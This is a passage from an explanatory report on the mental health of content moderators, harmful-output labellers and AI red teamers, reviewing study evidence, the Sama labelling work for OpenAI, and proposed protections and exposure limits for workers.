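Assessing depression doesn't require a qualifying event, so the comparison between the groups is fairer. Among the international moderators, 48.5% scored above the cut-off of 10 on a 27-point depression questionnaire. Among the American moderators, 42.1% did, but so did 30.8% of the labellers and support staff. The study was too small to tell whether the gap between the American moderators and the labellers and support staff was real. Some of the data came from the later part of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people were isolated and unhappy whatever their job.

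The interviews showed a clearer difference. Three moderators had a current mood disorder and nobody in the comparison group did. The paper reports that moderators were more than eight times as likely to have one. That figure rests on three people, and it must come from a statistical adjustment, because an ordinary ratio would require dividing by zero. Three months later, the groups no longer differed in mood disorders or depression severity.

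The finding on past depression rests on larger numbers, with 11 moderators affected compared with seven comparison workers. But the interviewers asked about people's whole lives, and nobody had assessed the moderators before they took the job. The work may have caused the depression, or people with a history of depression may have been more likely to take the job or stay in it. The comparison workers drank more than the moderators, and Gauthier and colleagues point out that customer support has its own stresses, including frustrated customers and strict schedules.

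The researchers also compared their questionnaire results with surveys of the general population, in which between 0.2% and 8.4% of people had PTSD within a year. Those surveys used diagnostic interviews, so they are more comparable to the moderators' interview figure of 5.3%, which falls inside that range, than to the questionnaire figure of 25.9%. The comparison for depression is less reassuring, because 15.8% of moderators had a current mood disorder, above the population range of 2.2% to 10.4% for major depression. However, the definitions differ slightly, and the moderators' figure comes from three people.

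### How one survey produced three distress rates

Two British surveys measured general distress with the CORE-10, a ten-question form that covers anxiety, depression, trauma, physical problems, daily functioning and risk of self-harm. Scores run from 0 to 40. Ruth Spence of Middlesex University and her colleagues ran the earlier one, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (2024), and recruited moderators through professional networks and social media. It gives three rates for the same people:

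- 34.6% had moderate to severe distress.
- 47.6% scored 13 or more, a level that often goes with clinical depression.
- 53.0% scored above 11, the point that separates people in treatment from the general public.

A vendor could accurately quote the survey's 34.6% and a campaigner its 53.0%. Later papers have also been unclear about the number of participants. Gauthier and colleagues give the sample size for the 53% as 167, the number who finished the whole survey, but 188 people completed the distress form.

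Nobody knows how many moderators saw the invitation to that survey, and people in distress may have been more likely to answer. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, reduced this problem by surveying one company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. The company employed about 200 moderators, and 160 replied. Of these, 24.4% had moderate to severe distress and 33.75% scored 13 or more.

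The lower rates fit the suspicion that open surveys attract unhappy people. But the company's moderators were also younger and mostly in Asia, and they had done the job for less than two years on average, compared with more than four in the earlier survey. Spence and DeMarco mention a study in which 17.2% of students had moderate to severe distress. The moderators were therefore worse off than another young group, but by less than a reader might assume from "one in four" alone.

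The paper's abstract gives the 24.4% result as "over a quarter", although it is just under a quarter. Middlesex University's press release, *New MDX study reveals impact of moderating harmful online content* (2025), repeats the error. It is small, but it shows why a buyer should take figures from the results section, where the counts usually are.

### Whether more exposure does more harm

Clients can control how much harmful material a worker sees, so they need to know whether the amount matters. Spence and DeMarco asked moderators how often they saw something distressing at work. The 46 who saw it every day scored about 4.5 points higher on the distress form than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and their secondary trauma scores were also higher. But the weekly and monthly group differed by only about 0.2 points from people who saw such material less often, so distress didn't rise steadily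 with exposure.

Gauthier and colleagues asked about hours instead, and found no clear link between the time a moderator spent on distressing material and symptoms of PTSD or depression. They suggest that hours varied too little for a link to appear. If so, the study reveals little about whether longer hours are harmful. Most of their moderators spent about four hours or less a day on such material, and the most common answer was two hours in the international group and three in the American one. Employers may have limited the hours on purpose.

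Their statistical method may also have hidden a link. They tested hours together with other factors, including how much intrusive memories of the work upset people. If longer hours do harm by causing upsetting memories, holding those memories constant removes some of the effect of hours. The same problem affects the 2024 survey. Daily exposure was also linked to more distress there, until the researchers accounted for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work and guilt about taking breaks. They concluded that a good working environment protects people, which may be true. But heavy exposure could itself make people feel guilty about breaks, and the researchers accept that the guilt could be a symptom of distress.

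The Spence surveys have the opposite weakness, because they depend on what moderators remember and consider distressing. Someone who is already anxious may find more of the queue upsetting and so report more exposure. Reported exposure would then be linked to anxiety even if the material had caused none of it.

Evidence from the police is mixed too. Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues (2023), in *The mental health of officials who regularly examine child sexual abuse material*, surveyed 500 American investigators and forensic examiners. They found almost no relation between participants' mental health and how long, how often or how much of this material they viewed. Investigators who more often saw violence beyond the sexual abuse had slightly more post-traumatic symptoms, and those who watched many videos had slightly more depression and anxiety. But the researchers made about 50 such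 comparisons, enough to produce two or three such links by chance. Control over one's workload and learning how cases ended were more strongly linked to good mental health.

Moderators rarely have either. An investigator who views abuse images may help to rescue a child, while a moderator deletes the post and opens the next one. The survey also reached only people still doing the work, and those most harmed by it may have left. The survey is therefore a poor guide to how much a moderator can safely watch.

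On balance, daily exposure probably adds to distress, and working conditions probably affect how much. None of these studies establishes a safe number of hours. The lack of a link between exposure and distress among people who do two to four hours a day is not evidence that eight hours would be safe.

### The Kenyan diagnoses

Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, assessed 144 of the 185 former moderators at Sama in Nairobi who are suing Meta and Sama. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reported that he classed 81% of those he assessed as having "severe" PTSD. The moderators' lawyers filed his reports in court on 4 December 2024. Meta declined to comment on the reports because of the litigation, but said that moderators could blur graphic content or view it in black and white.

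Eighty-one per cent of 144 is about 117 people. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* says "more than 140" were diagnosed with severe PTSD, anxiety and depression, which conflates the total number of people with any diagnosis and the number with severe PTSD. Foxglove's Martha Dark said the work had traumatised "100 percent" of those tested.

Kanyanya examined volunteers from a group that had already decided to sue. Healthy former colleagues had less reason to join the claim or see a psychiatrist. But self-selection can't explain the whole result. If Kanyanya's diagnoses are right and no one else had severe PTSD, the 117 people he diagnosed with it would still be 63% of the claimants. If they all belonged to the group of 260 that Sama laid off in 2023, they would be 45% of that group, several times the rate in any general population.

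So selection matters less than whether the diagnoses are right and what caused the symptoms. Kanyanya is a senior psychiatrist, and a clinical assessment is better evidence than a questionnaire score. But he also gave an affidavit supporting the moderators' case, and each of them is seeking 50 million Kenyan shillings for mental distress alone, according to The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*. This doesn't mean anyone is dishonest, but PTSD diagnoses depend heavily on what patients say, so the court would learn more if a psychiatrist chosen by neither side re-examined a random sample of the claimants. The court should also check which interview Kanyanya used and how he separated severe cases from moderate ones.

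Even a correct diagnosis doesn't show what caused the symptoms. Kanyanya examined the moderators about a year after they stopped the work. By then they had lost their jobs and were in a legal fight, and some were migrants who came from countries at war or had depended on Sama for their permits. Nobody examined a comparison group, such as migrants from the same countries who had other jobs in Nairobi, so we can't tell how much of the 81% the videos caused.

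The content of the symptoms does point to the work. One moderator's medical record describes nightmares about the material, and another former moderator told CNN that she had feared dotted patterns ever since she saw an image of maggots in a decomposing hand. Kanyanya stated that many of those he examined cried and seemed to relive what they had seen. The diagnoses are strong evidence that many of these people were seriously ill and reasonable evidence that moderation contributed, but they can't be used to estimate the rate of illness among moderators elsewhere.

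The Kenyan figure of 81% and the Seattle figure of 5.3% could both be accurate for the people they describe. More than half of the Seattle moderators earned at least $90,000 a year, and on average they spent under five hours a day on distressing material. They were still employed when the researchers met them. The Kenyans told Kanyanya that they had reviewed graphic content for eight hours without a break, and for ten hours on some days.

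### What nobody has measured about labellers

Interviewers found no current PTSD in Gauthier's comparison group of data labellers, but people could join that group only if they did not expect to see distressing material at work. The study included them to show what happens in a similar job without such material. Their results therefore don't show that labelling threats, abuse or self-harm is safe, though a vendor that sells this work might cite them as if they did.

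Gauthier and colleagues suggest that red teamers could face similar risks, since they also face repeated exposure and pressure from the organisation. This is a sensible inference from moderators, but the researchers didn't test any red teamers. None of the studies described above measured how many harmful-output labellers have PTSD or depression. A buyer can pay for that measurement, but until someone does it, the buyer has no good basis for assuming that the rate is as high as the moderators' or much lower.

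### A plan for measuring harm

Workers should first be assessed after they accept the job and before they see any harmful material, including the examples in training. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators at the outsourcing firm TaskUs, where the researchers also worked. The study is valuable because it followed people over time, which few others have done, but its "baseline" came when moderators had been in the job for an average of two months, so it missed any harm from the first weeks.

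The plan also needs a comparison group, ideally people who label harmless material at the same vendor, with the same pay, hours and targets. TaskUs had no comparison group because its researchers thought it unethical to deny anyone the company's resilience training. Workers who already label harmless material can have the same training and support, so that objection doesn't apply to them. The two groups may differ before they start, so the researchers should compare how much each group changes from its baseline.

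All workers should fill in short questionnaires on PTSD, depression and physical symptoms every three months. They should answer the PTSD questions whether or not they report a qualifying trauma, and researchers should ask separately whether any trauma came from work. Clinicians should then interview everyone who scores above a cut-off and a random sample of those below it, because a questionnaire can miss people who have a disorder and flag people who don't. Researchers should take exposure data from the labelling software, which can record hours, item counts and harm categories more reliably than workers can recall them.

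If about a quarter of workers score above a questionnaire's cut-off, a survey needs roughly 290 workers to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. Few labelling projects are that large, so clients may have to pool results across several vendors. A small team can still report counts, such as "three of 22", with the name of the questionnaire and the cut-off. The researchers should choose both before they see any answers.

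Follow-up surveys need to continue after workers leave. Only 131 of the 311 TaskUs moderators had data from the last survey, 11 to 16 months into the job. The other 180 may have left the company, skipped the survey or joined too late to reach it. The published averages imply that burnout in this group had already risen by about 1.4 points between the first two surveys, compared with 0.8 among those who remained. The difference is small on a scale of 10 to 50, but it suggests that the moderators missing from the last survey were doing worse than those who stayed. A client can reduce this gap in the data by paying former workers to answer questions for at least a year after they leave, and by recording why each person left.

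Finally, managers must not see anyone's answers. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, three in ten moderators were at least somewhat worried about the confidentiality of their employer's wellbeing service, and workers who have the same worry about a survey could easily hide their symptoms. An outside research group should therefore hold the names and give the vendor and client only totals for groups of ten or more. The contract should forbid using the results to hire, rank or dismiss anyone. If a worker's answers suggest an immediate risk of suicide, the researchers should contact the worker and an independent clinician without involving the supervisor.

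## How labelling and provoking harmful outputs differs from moderation

Nobody has measured how many harmful-output labellers or red teamers become ill, so a buyer has to reason from the research on moderators and needs to know how the jobs differ. The five most important differences are whether the victims are real, whether the material is text or images, whether the worker only sees harmful material or helps produce it, how long the exposure lasts, and whether the worker finds out what the work achieved. Some of these should make AI work safer than moderation, and others may make it worse. One project in Nairobi put both jobs under the same employer.

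### OpenAI's labelling project at Sama

GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, had learned from hundreds of billions of words of internet text and was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. OpenAI needed labelled examples to train a classifier to catch such text. From November 2021, it sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, the vendor that also moderated Facebook. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that some passages described child sexual abuse, murder, suicide, torture and self-harm in graphic detail. The TIME article draws on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four of the workers. OpenAI confirmed that the workers had contributed to a detector it later built into ChatGPT, and said their work also helped to remove toxic material from training data.

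Three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, covered sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Around three dozen people worked on them, in one team for each subject. A former moderator estimated that 1,500 people at Sama labelled data for ChatGPT and similar products, so that figure must include many who did other work.

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2. The most junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, had a basic salary of $170 a month, a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit, and commission for accuracy and speed. That came to at least $1.32 an hour after tax, or $1.44 for someone who exceeded every target. Quality analysts, who checked the labels, could reach $2. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52. Sama said workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 after tax, but declined to say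 which jobs paid near the top of that range. It also said the $12.50 covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. The difference between the $12.50 and the labellers' pay was therefore not all profit, but Sama gave no breakdown. Perrigo had seen payslips, so his range of $1.32 to $2 is probably the better guide to what most of the team received.

Three workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, each from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Sama said the figure was 70, and OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets. Even 250 passages would leave about two minutes for each, more than the 50 seconds that one of Sama's Facebook moderators had per item. But a person reading non-stop at 250 words a minute could finish 250 passages in a shift only if they averaged about 540 words or fewer.

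All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic sexual passage, and said that by Friday "you are disturbed from thinking through that picture". They said the counselling was rare and unhelpful because Sama wanted them to keep working. Two said they could attend only group sessions, and one said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama replied that workers could see licensed therapists at any time, alone or in groups.

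Four interviews can't show how common such distress was in the team, but they suggest that it can develop quickly. At $12.50 an hour, the full $200,000 would have paid for 16,000 hours, or about 50 nine-hour shifts for each of 36 people, and OpenAI did not pay the full amount. If Sama billed all the work at that rate, these labellers spent weeks on the material, whereas many moderators spend years.

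OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. OpenAI's "previous understanding" was that workers had individual counselling, a limit on explicit material and the right to refuse any task without penalty. The wording suggests that OpenAI had relied on assurances instead of asking the workers.

In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot, in which its staff collected sexual and violent images for OpenAI. The images appear to have been unrelated to ChatGPT. OpenAI said only that it wanted them to make its tools safer. A billing document shows that Sama delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, about 56 cents each. The document lists some under OpenAI's internal code for child sexual abuse, and others under codes for rape and for graphic death or injury.

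Sama said its agreement had not mentioned illegal content, and that OpenAI sent further instructions referring to "some illegal categories" only after work had begun. Sama's East African team objected. Sama ended the pilot, gave notice on all its other OpenAI work and dismissed staff who had not put the request through proper checks. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child abuse. It first confirmed that the batch included that category, then said it had not opened the files and couldn't confirm what they showed. Both statements could be true if OpenAI relied on Sama's labels for the first. The instructions would show which company was at fault, but neither company quoted them in full in its statement.

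Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022, eight months early, and gave the image request as the reason. Workers said their managers cited TIME's investigation of Sama's Facebook site, published on 14 February. Three days after it appeared, Sama's chief executive told senior staff that the OpenAI work would wind down. Both reasons may have contributed. At a meeting that month, Sama told the labellers it no longer wanted to expose them to such content, and they answered that the job supported their families. Most moved to lower-paid work without the $70 bonus, and the others lost their jobs.

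### Real victims and invented ones

A moderator who watches a killing knows that someone died, and may know the victim, as the Ethiopian moderator in Nairobi did. A chatbot's account of a killing has no real victim, so the person who rates it has nobody to recognise or fear for. This should lower the risk of harm. However, no researcher has given workers comparable real and synthetic material and tracked the effects.

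Labellers also can't always tell whether a text describes real abuse. Much of the text that OpenAI sent to Sama appeared to come from the internet, where a description of abuse may be a confession, a news report or fiction. In March 2022 one labeller asked OpenAI's researchers whether an explicit story from an erotica site about a comic-book character counted as sexual violence, because the character's consent became unclear as the story went on. The documents that Perrigo saw contain no reply. Although the story was fiction, the labeller had to read the assault closely to judge it.

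Invented material can also be about the person who reads it. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* studied 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities, whom many employers and acquaintances treat as inferior. The participants tried to make chatbots express this prejudice. Some found the replies funny at first, but less so as the replies became more realistic and closer to their own lives. Knowing that a machine wrote an insult may therefore be little help to a worker from the group it targets.

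### Text and images

Images and video are probably harder on workers than text. *Organization Matters* is based on interviews with 17 people in or close to red teaming in China. The strain was greatest for those who handled images and video, particularly when they had to label graphic or pornographic material to train a model. One of the two women interviewed said a male colleague who had since resigned told her that AI-generated pornography had affected his sex life. She said managers gradually gave all such testing to women, whom they considered more stable and less likely to quit. This is one person's account of one company, but any buyer should look out for managers passing harmful work to people who complain less.

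Harmful text is easier to bear than images or video, but tools can do less to soften it. Moderation software can blur a picture or turn it grey, and can mute a video or change its speed. In the AURA survey, by Zhang and colleagues, workers rated speed controls for video and audio as the most useful protective tool, and those with longer unbroken exposure found blurring more useful. Labellers can't judge a blurred sentence, but software can warn them of its category before they read it, and workers in the survey rated automatic warnings almost as highly as speed controls.

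Text alone can upset people. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), from the AI laboratory DeepMind, includes a short survey of people who rated toxic text. 30.2% said the task affected their wellbeing "much more" than similar tasks without such language, and 32.1% said "a bit more". These percentages are consistent with a group of only 53 people. The researchers also asked each person several times and counted the worst answer, which makes the result look more negative. The question was about discomfort, so the results don't show how many raters became ill, but they are enough to reject the idea that people who rate text need no protection.

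### Playing the attacker

Unlike moderators, who receive harmful material that somebody else made, red teamers help to make it, sometimes by playing a harasser, a trafficker or a terrorist (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*). Some also study real offenders first. One worker whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talk, then shared what they learned with the team.

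*When Testing AI Tests Us*, by Sachin Pendse and colleagues, argues that playing a malicious role is a hazard separate from seeing the results. It draws on evidence that people suffer more from taking part in harm than from witnessing it. American veterans who had killed in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers allowed for how much violence each had seen. Slaughterhouse workers have raised rates of depression, anxiety and intrusive thoughts. Pendse and colleagues attribute this to moral injury and to the distress people feel when they don't act like the person they think they ought to be.

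A red teamer hurts nobody, but the paper argues that pretending can still harm the person doing it. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants who gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner showed physical signs of stress, although they knew she wasn't real. Some actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees also began to notice similar symptoms in their own lives. The paper recommends two practices from the theatre. In debriefing, people discuss with colleagues how a role felt. In de-roling, they use a routine to separate themselves from it, which for a red teamer could be as simple as keeping a separate username for attacks.

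These comparisons are weaker than they look. The veterans had killed people, and typing a sentence has no comparable consequence. Slaughterhouse workers kill animals, and their jobs may harm them in other ways. The virtual-reality experiment is closer, but it measured stress during the session, not lasting illness, and people reacted less when the learner communicated only by text, as a chatbot does. The actors chose to play someone else, as red teamers do, but the paper describes cases without estimating how common they are. It also reports that 93.1% of moderators in the 2024 Middlesex survey had moderate to severe distress, but the survey's figure was 34.6%.

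Testimony from red teamers also supports Pendse and colleagues' argument that writing prompts matters as well as seeing the outputs. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at getting harmful output from a model, the worse they could feel about themselves. One worker preferred a prepared list of prompts because it reassured them that "I didn't come up with this". The same output may therefore cause less guilt when someone else wrote the prompt.

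But only nine of the 67 people surveyed and seven of the 22 interviewed did any red teaming, and most respondents were full-time employees. The researchers later presented eleven problems from the study to 14 workers in workshops, and moral injury was among the three that drew the least agreement. Only one workshop participant described themselves as an AI tester, so the vote mainly shows what moderators and other content staff thought.

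The later papers don't add much independent evidence either. Both Gillespie and colleagues and Pendse and colleagues cite the AURA interviews on moral injury, and one Microsoft researcher, Jina Suh, co-wrote all three papers. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that little empirical research exists.

The main contrary evidence comes from Anthropic. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 324 American crowdworkers who tried to make an AI assistant say offensive and harmful things. The work ran from November 2021 to June 2022, so it overlapped with Sama's labelling for OpenAI. The researchers report that the red teamers enjoyed the work and had no significant negative emotions. Pendse and colleagues accept this but say that other red teamers have had worse experiences.

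Unlike Sama's labellers, Anthropic's workers saw clear warnings, chose topics they could tolerate, and could stop after a set of five short conversations. About 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so people who disliked the task may have left. The paper's appendix also links its wellbeing survey to a separate task, reviewing finished transcripts, so the conclusion about the attackers may rest more on informal feedback. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that provoking a model harms most people who try it.

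In two pilots for DeepMind's *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), 120 people tried to make a chatbot break its rules. Of these, 106 thought they had seen no harmful language. Seven said the work affected their wellbeing less than similar tasks without harmful language, and seven said the effect was about the same. On another of the project's tasks, 13 of 209 raters (6.2%) reported a worse effect. Red teamers see disturbing output only when an attack succeeds, so as models refuse more requests, casual testers may see very little while the most skilled see the worst material.

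The Korean experiment is the only one of these studies that tested red teamers before and after an attack session. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* reports that distress and negative feelings rose after 45 minutes. Both average increases were large by statistical convention, at about one standard deviation of the individual changes. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma against their group and thought less well of its standing, but their own self-esteem and positive feelings did not change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, including a pounding heart, shame and doubts about their future. Yet 14 said 45 minutes was too short. People can find the work absorbing and still be hurt by it, so a worker's enthusiasm is not a reliable sign that the work is safe for them.

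The experiment had no group that only read the chatbots' replies, so it can't separate the effect of provoking an insult from the effect of receiving one. The researchers turned away seven applicants with possible signs of trauma, and an unscreened group might have reacted more strongly. They took measurements straight after the session, and nobody later reported lasting distress to them.

A better test would show the same outputs to two groups, have only one of them write the prompts, and follow both for several months. Zhang and colleagues call for such a comparison. Until then, the most reasonable view is that playing a malicious role makes some people feel guilty, but nobody has shown that it causes lasting illness. Debriefing and prepared prompts cost little, so a buyer doesn't need to wait for proof before providing them.

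### How long the exposure lasts

Red teamers in the AURA survey spent a median of 15 hours a week on potentially harmful content and 1.5 hours a day without a break. Across the whole sample, the median unbroken stretch was 3.5 hours, and 61.2% of respondents spent 30 to 40 hours a week on such content. Shorter exposure should lower the risk. Among all 67 workers, those with more weekly hours and longer unbroken stretches slept worse (correlations of 0.36 and 0.43, respectively). This is a reason to limit both unbroken stretches and weekly hours, though a single survey can't show that the hours caused the poor sleep.

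The red teamers' advantage of shorter hours may not last, and the median behind it comes from only nine people. In 2023 few companies treated red teaming as a full-time job, so the hours were probably short more because the occupation was new than because companies deliberately limited them. Several workers already expected demand to grow, and one said the team's sessions were always overbooked. Red teamers also described feeling guilty despite the short hours.

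Red teamers used professional support less than other workers did. All 67 respondents had access to it, and 71.6% had used it, but only five of the nine red teamers had. One interviewee did not feel affected enough to go, and another said wellbeing sessions were "not for vendors". Gillespie and colleagues warn organisers that workers may need a therapist even if none of them visits one.

At Sama, the labellers who read text for OpenAI worked nine-hour shifts, as did the Facebook moderators. In *Going PLACES* (2026), a project in which students in the Global South tested image generators, the organisers advised participants to split the work into shorter chunks and take frequent breaks, and let them drop out at any time without consequences. An employee with a quota of 150 passages a shift can't follow that advice unless the vendor lowers the quota.

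### Finding out what the work achieved

The American police investigators who learned how their cases ended tended to have better mental health. A moderator at least sees a post disappear, but a labeller doesn't, and the classifier trained on the labels may come into use after the labeller has left. Labelling is worse than moderation in this respect, although nobody has measured how much the difference affects labellers' health.

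Red teaming could be better for workers than moderation or labelling, because a client can fix a fault and let the person who found it try again. Anthropic's crowdworkers said the aim of making AI less harmful motivated them, and some of the Korean participants felt they were protecting other people from prejudice. But the client has to tell workers when a fault is fixed. Lack of closure was one of the six problems that AURA's workshop participants agreed with most strongly. One interviewee complained that people notice red teaming only when something goes wrong.

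Some employers don't want to hear what their red teams find. In *Organization Matters*, 11 interviewees said testing began only after developers had built the software, when repairs were expensive. One said that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the defending team should win. Another, who had found a serious weakness in a weather forecasting system, said angry managers ordered the team to stop. Someone who finds a danger and then watches the company ignore it may also be at risk of moral injury, though the interviewers didn't measure this. A client can easily avoid this risk by telling red teamers which faults it has fixed and why it left the others.

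### Protections for each task

Gauthier and colleagues suggest extending moderators' protections to red teaming. That is a sound starting point, but copying a moderation policy unchanged would give text labellers a blurring tool they can't use and give red teamers no help with guilt.

Some projects have begun to adapt. For *SURE* (2026), a framework for building safety data, the researchers told their data company to warn crowdworkers about harmful content, and used a language model to write some of the examples so that people handled less of it. Warnings matter particularly for freelancers. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) points out that freelancers are less likely than full-time moderators to have a human resources department or a counselling service, so the task page may be the only place where anyone tells them about the risk.

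The table gives the minimum protections for each task. It rests partly on judgement, because nobody has tested these combinations on AI workers. If one person does several tasks, the vendor should apply the protections for every task.

| Task | Protections to keep from moderation | What to add or change |
|---|---|---|
| Rating text | Warning before each batch; daily limit; breaks without approval; right to refuse; confidential counselling | Say whether the text is real, invented or of unknown origin; set quotas by length as well as number of passages; answer questions about difficult cases |
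| Rating images or video | Everything for rating text, plus blurring, greyscale, muted sound and speed controls | Treat realistic synthetic images like real ones; when a worker objects, reduce the exposure instead of moving all of it to colleagues |
| Writing harmful prompts | Warning, daily limit, breaks, right to refuse and counselling | Choice of topics and roles; prepared prompts; debriefing and de-roling; no pressure to attack one's own group; news of which faults the client fixed |
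| Checking real abuse material | All the protections for images, with the strictest time limits; trained volunteers only; continuing health checks | Written legal clearance before anyone collects or opens a file; a named person at the client who answers for the instructions; no transfer from other work without fresh consent |

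## Limiting exposure and providing care

When moderators complained about what they had to watch, the companies often answered by describing their counselling. Counselling matters, but an employer should consider it last, because it starts after a worker has seen the material. A factory manager dealing with a toxic chemical first tries to do without it, then to use less of it, and only then hands out gloves. Employers should deal with harmful content in the same order: avoid having a person look at it, reduce how much each person sees, make the rest less vivid, prepare people for it, and treat those it hurts. Researchers have run randomised trials of blurring and of one treatment for intrusive memories, but have barely tested daily limits or honest job adverts.

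### Avoiding human viewing

Matching software lets an employer block known abuse images without anyone opening them. It computes a digital fingerprint of each picture and compares it with a list of fingerprints of confirmed abuse images. Good systems can still match a picture after someone has resized or slightly edited it. A client should run this software on any images it collects from the internet before labellers see them. The software can't identify a picture that a model has just generated, because its fingerprint isn't on any list yet.

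Sampling reduces workers' exposure when the client only wants to know how common something is. Suppose 5% of 10,000 chatbot replies are severe. Workers could check a random sample of 1,550 replies to estimate that share to within about one percentage point, and they would see about 78 severe replies instead of 500. But a sample gives labels only for the items in it, and a client training a classifier usually needs many more labels.

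The client can label those with an AI rater, a language model that reads the written categories and an item and returns a label. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) compared AI raters with crowdworkers on social media posts about US elections. The models did about as well as the people and agreed with one another more often. That agreement is limited evidence of accuracy, because models trained on similar text can all make the same mistake. Crowdworkers' demographics also affected their labels in the study. A client that switches to AI raters still has to ask whose judgement the labels represent, since the models learned from people too.

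Other comparisons are less favourable to AI raters. For *AICompanionBench* (2026), a test set of conversations with AI companions, one trained annotator and six open models labelled the same 2,123 conversations. Their agreement was 0.59 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Newer models may do better. With only one human annotator, it is unclear who was right when the annotator and the models disagreed.

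*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, found that software wrongly flagged comments as anti-immigrant, and that its most confident errors were concentrated on comments that criticised immigration policy. Many systems send people only the items the software is unsure about, so they would miss these errors. The paper recommends that people review flagged items, especially on topics where human and AI labels often differ.

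People also notice problems that no existing category covers. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), 637 annotators left 5,372 comments explaining their safety ratings of AI-generated images. Distortions in the pictures and mismatches with the prompt influenced their judgements, although the form asked only about bias, sexual content and violence. An AI rater applying the same form would have produced labels without these explanations.

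Clients should therefore test an AI rater on their own material before relying on it. *Rating the Raters* (2026) warns that high accuracy on benchmarks may not carry over to sensitive tasks such as detecting hate speech. A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) also wanted strict preliminary tests, and said that good AI raters are expensive to run at scale. The paper also reports that access to commercial models can be a problem, because the work involves generating and evaluating harmful content.

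A sensible arrangement is to have people label a small test set, AI raters do most of the labeling, and people check a sample of the results. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system of this kind, in which trained professionals check only selected items. The system uses its labels to measure how common violations are, never to remove posts. Errors matter more when labels train a safety classifier, so that work needs more human checks.

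Automation can reduce workers' total exposure and still make an individual's job worse. Suppose 500 items in a batch of 10,000 are severe, and software settles 9,000 items, including 100 of the severe ones. People now see 400 severe items instead of 500, but the severe share of their work rises from 5% to 40%. The number of severe items each worker sees depends on how many workers the vendor keeps.

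| | Ten people, no software | Ten people, with software | One person, with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items per person | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Severe items per person | 50 | 40 | 400 |
| Severe share of the work | 5% | 40% | 40% |

If the vendor keeps all ten people, each of them sees a slightly smaller amount of severe material and has much more time for it. If it dismisses nine of them, the one who stays sees eight times as much severe material as before. A client that asks only how many items the software has settled won't notice the difference, so it should also ask how many severe items each person sees per day.

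Checking the software adds little exposure. A random sample of 450 of the 9,000 settled items would include about five severe ones. However, a sample this small would miss most rare mistakes. If the software had passed 20 severe items as safe, the check would find only one on average. Where a miss would be dangerous, the client has to accept a larger check.

Having several people label each item increases exposure. In the *ShieldCLIP* study, three people judged each of the 1,000 image-caption pairs, for a total of 3,000 viewings. With three people per item, the 400 severe items in the example would require 1,200 viewings. The vendor could avoid most of these viewings by asking for more opinions only when the first person disagrees with the software.

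### Reducing what each person sees

After software has removed what it can, the employer should limit how much severe material each person sees in a day. A limit on hours alone isn't enough, because one hour's work may be mostly harmless text and another's may be 40% severe. The labelling software should count severe items as well as minutes, and stop sending severe items when the worker reaches either limit. No study has established a safe number of hours, so the first limit will be a guess, and the employer should lower it if workers' symptoms get worse.

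Zhang and colleagues surveyed and interviewed workers for AURA. Many felt pressure to work long hours because their employers measured time or the number of items reviewed. They were more receptive to measures that also accounted for how severe the content was.

Rotation moves people between severe and milder work. Spence and DeMarco recommend rotating content types and making breaks mandatory, although their survey tested neither. They found a link between daily exposure and distress, but the survey can't show that the schedule caused the distress. The link is therefore only weak support for giving each person severe work on one or two days a week instead of a little every day.

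Rotating workers to milder content fails if that content is still harmful. Savio and colleagues report that TaskUs teams assigned to less severe content still occasionally saw plainly harmful material. Workers can also be exposed in the office itself. One worker told Zhang and colleagues about walking past coworkers' screens and being shocked by what was on them. Workers on a rest day from severe content should therefore sit away from the people reviewing it, and the employer should check the logs to see what the "mild" queue actually contained.

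Paid breaks work best when the employer schedules them. TaskUs held its wellness sessions during the paid shift, and attendance was 80% to 90%. Time away from the screen is a safer choice than looking at pleasant images. Savio and colleagues cite an experiment in which moderators viewed cute or awe-inspiring images during breaks, and those with more than two years' experience reported higher stress afterwards.

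Limits and breaks do little good if the quota stays the same. A labeller with 400 items and eight hours has 72 seconds for each item. If a new limit cuts labelling time to six hours but the quota doesn't change, the labeller has 54 seconds for each and sees as much harmful material as before in less time. The problem shows up as a drop in the average time per item after the limit takes effect. The employer has to cut the quota too, and the contract price has to cover the lost output.

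### Softening the material

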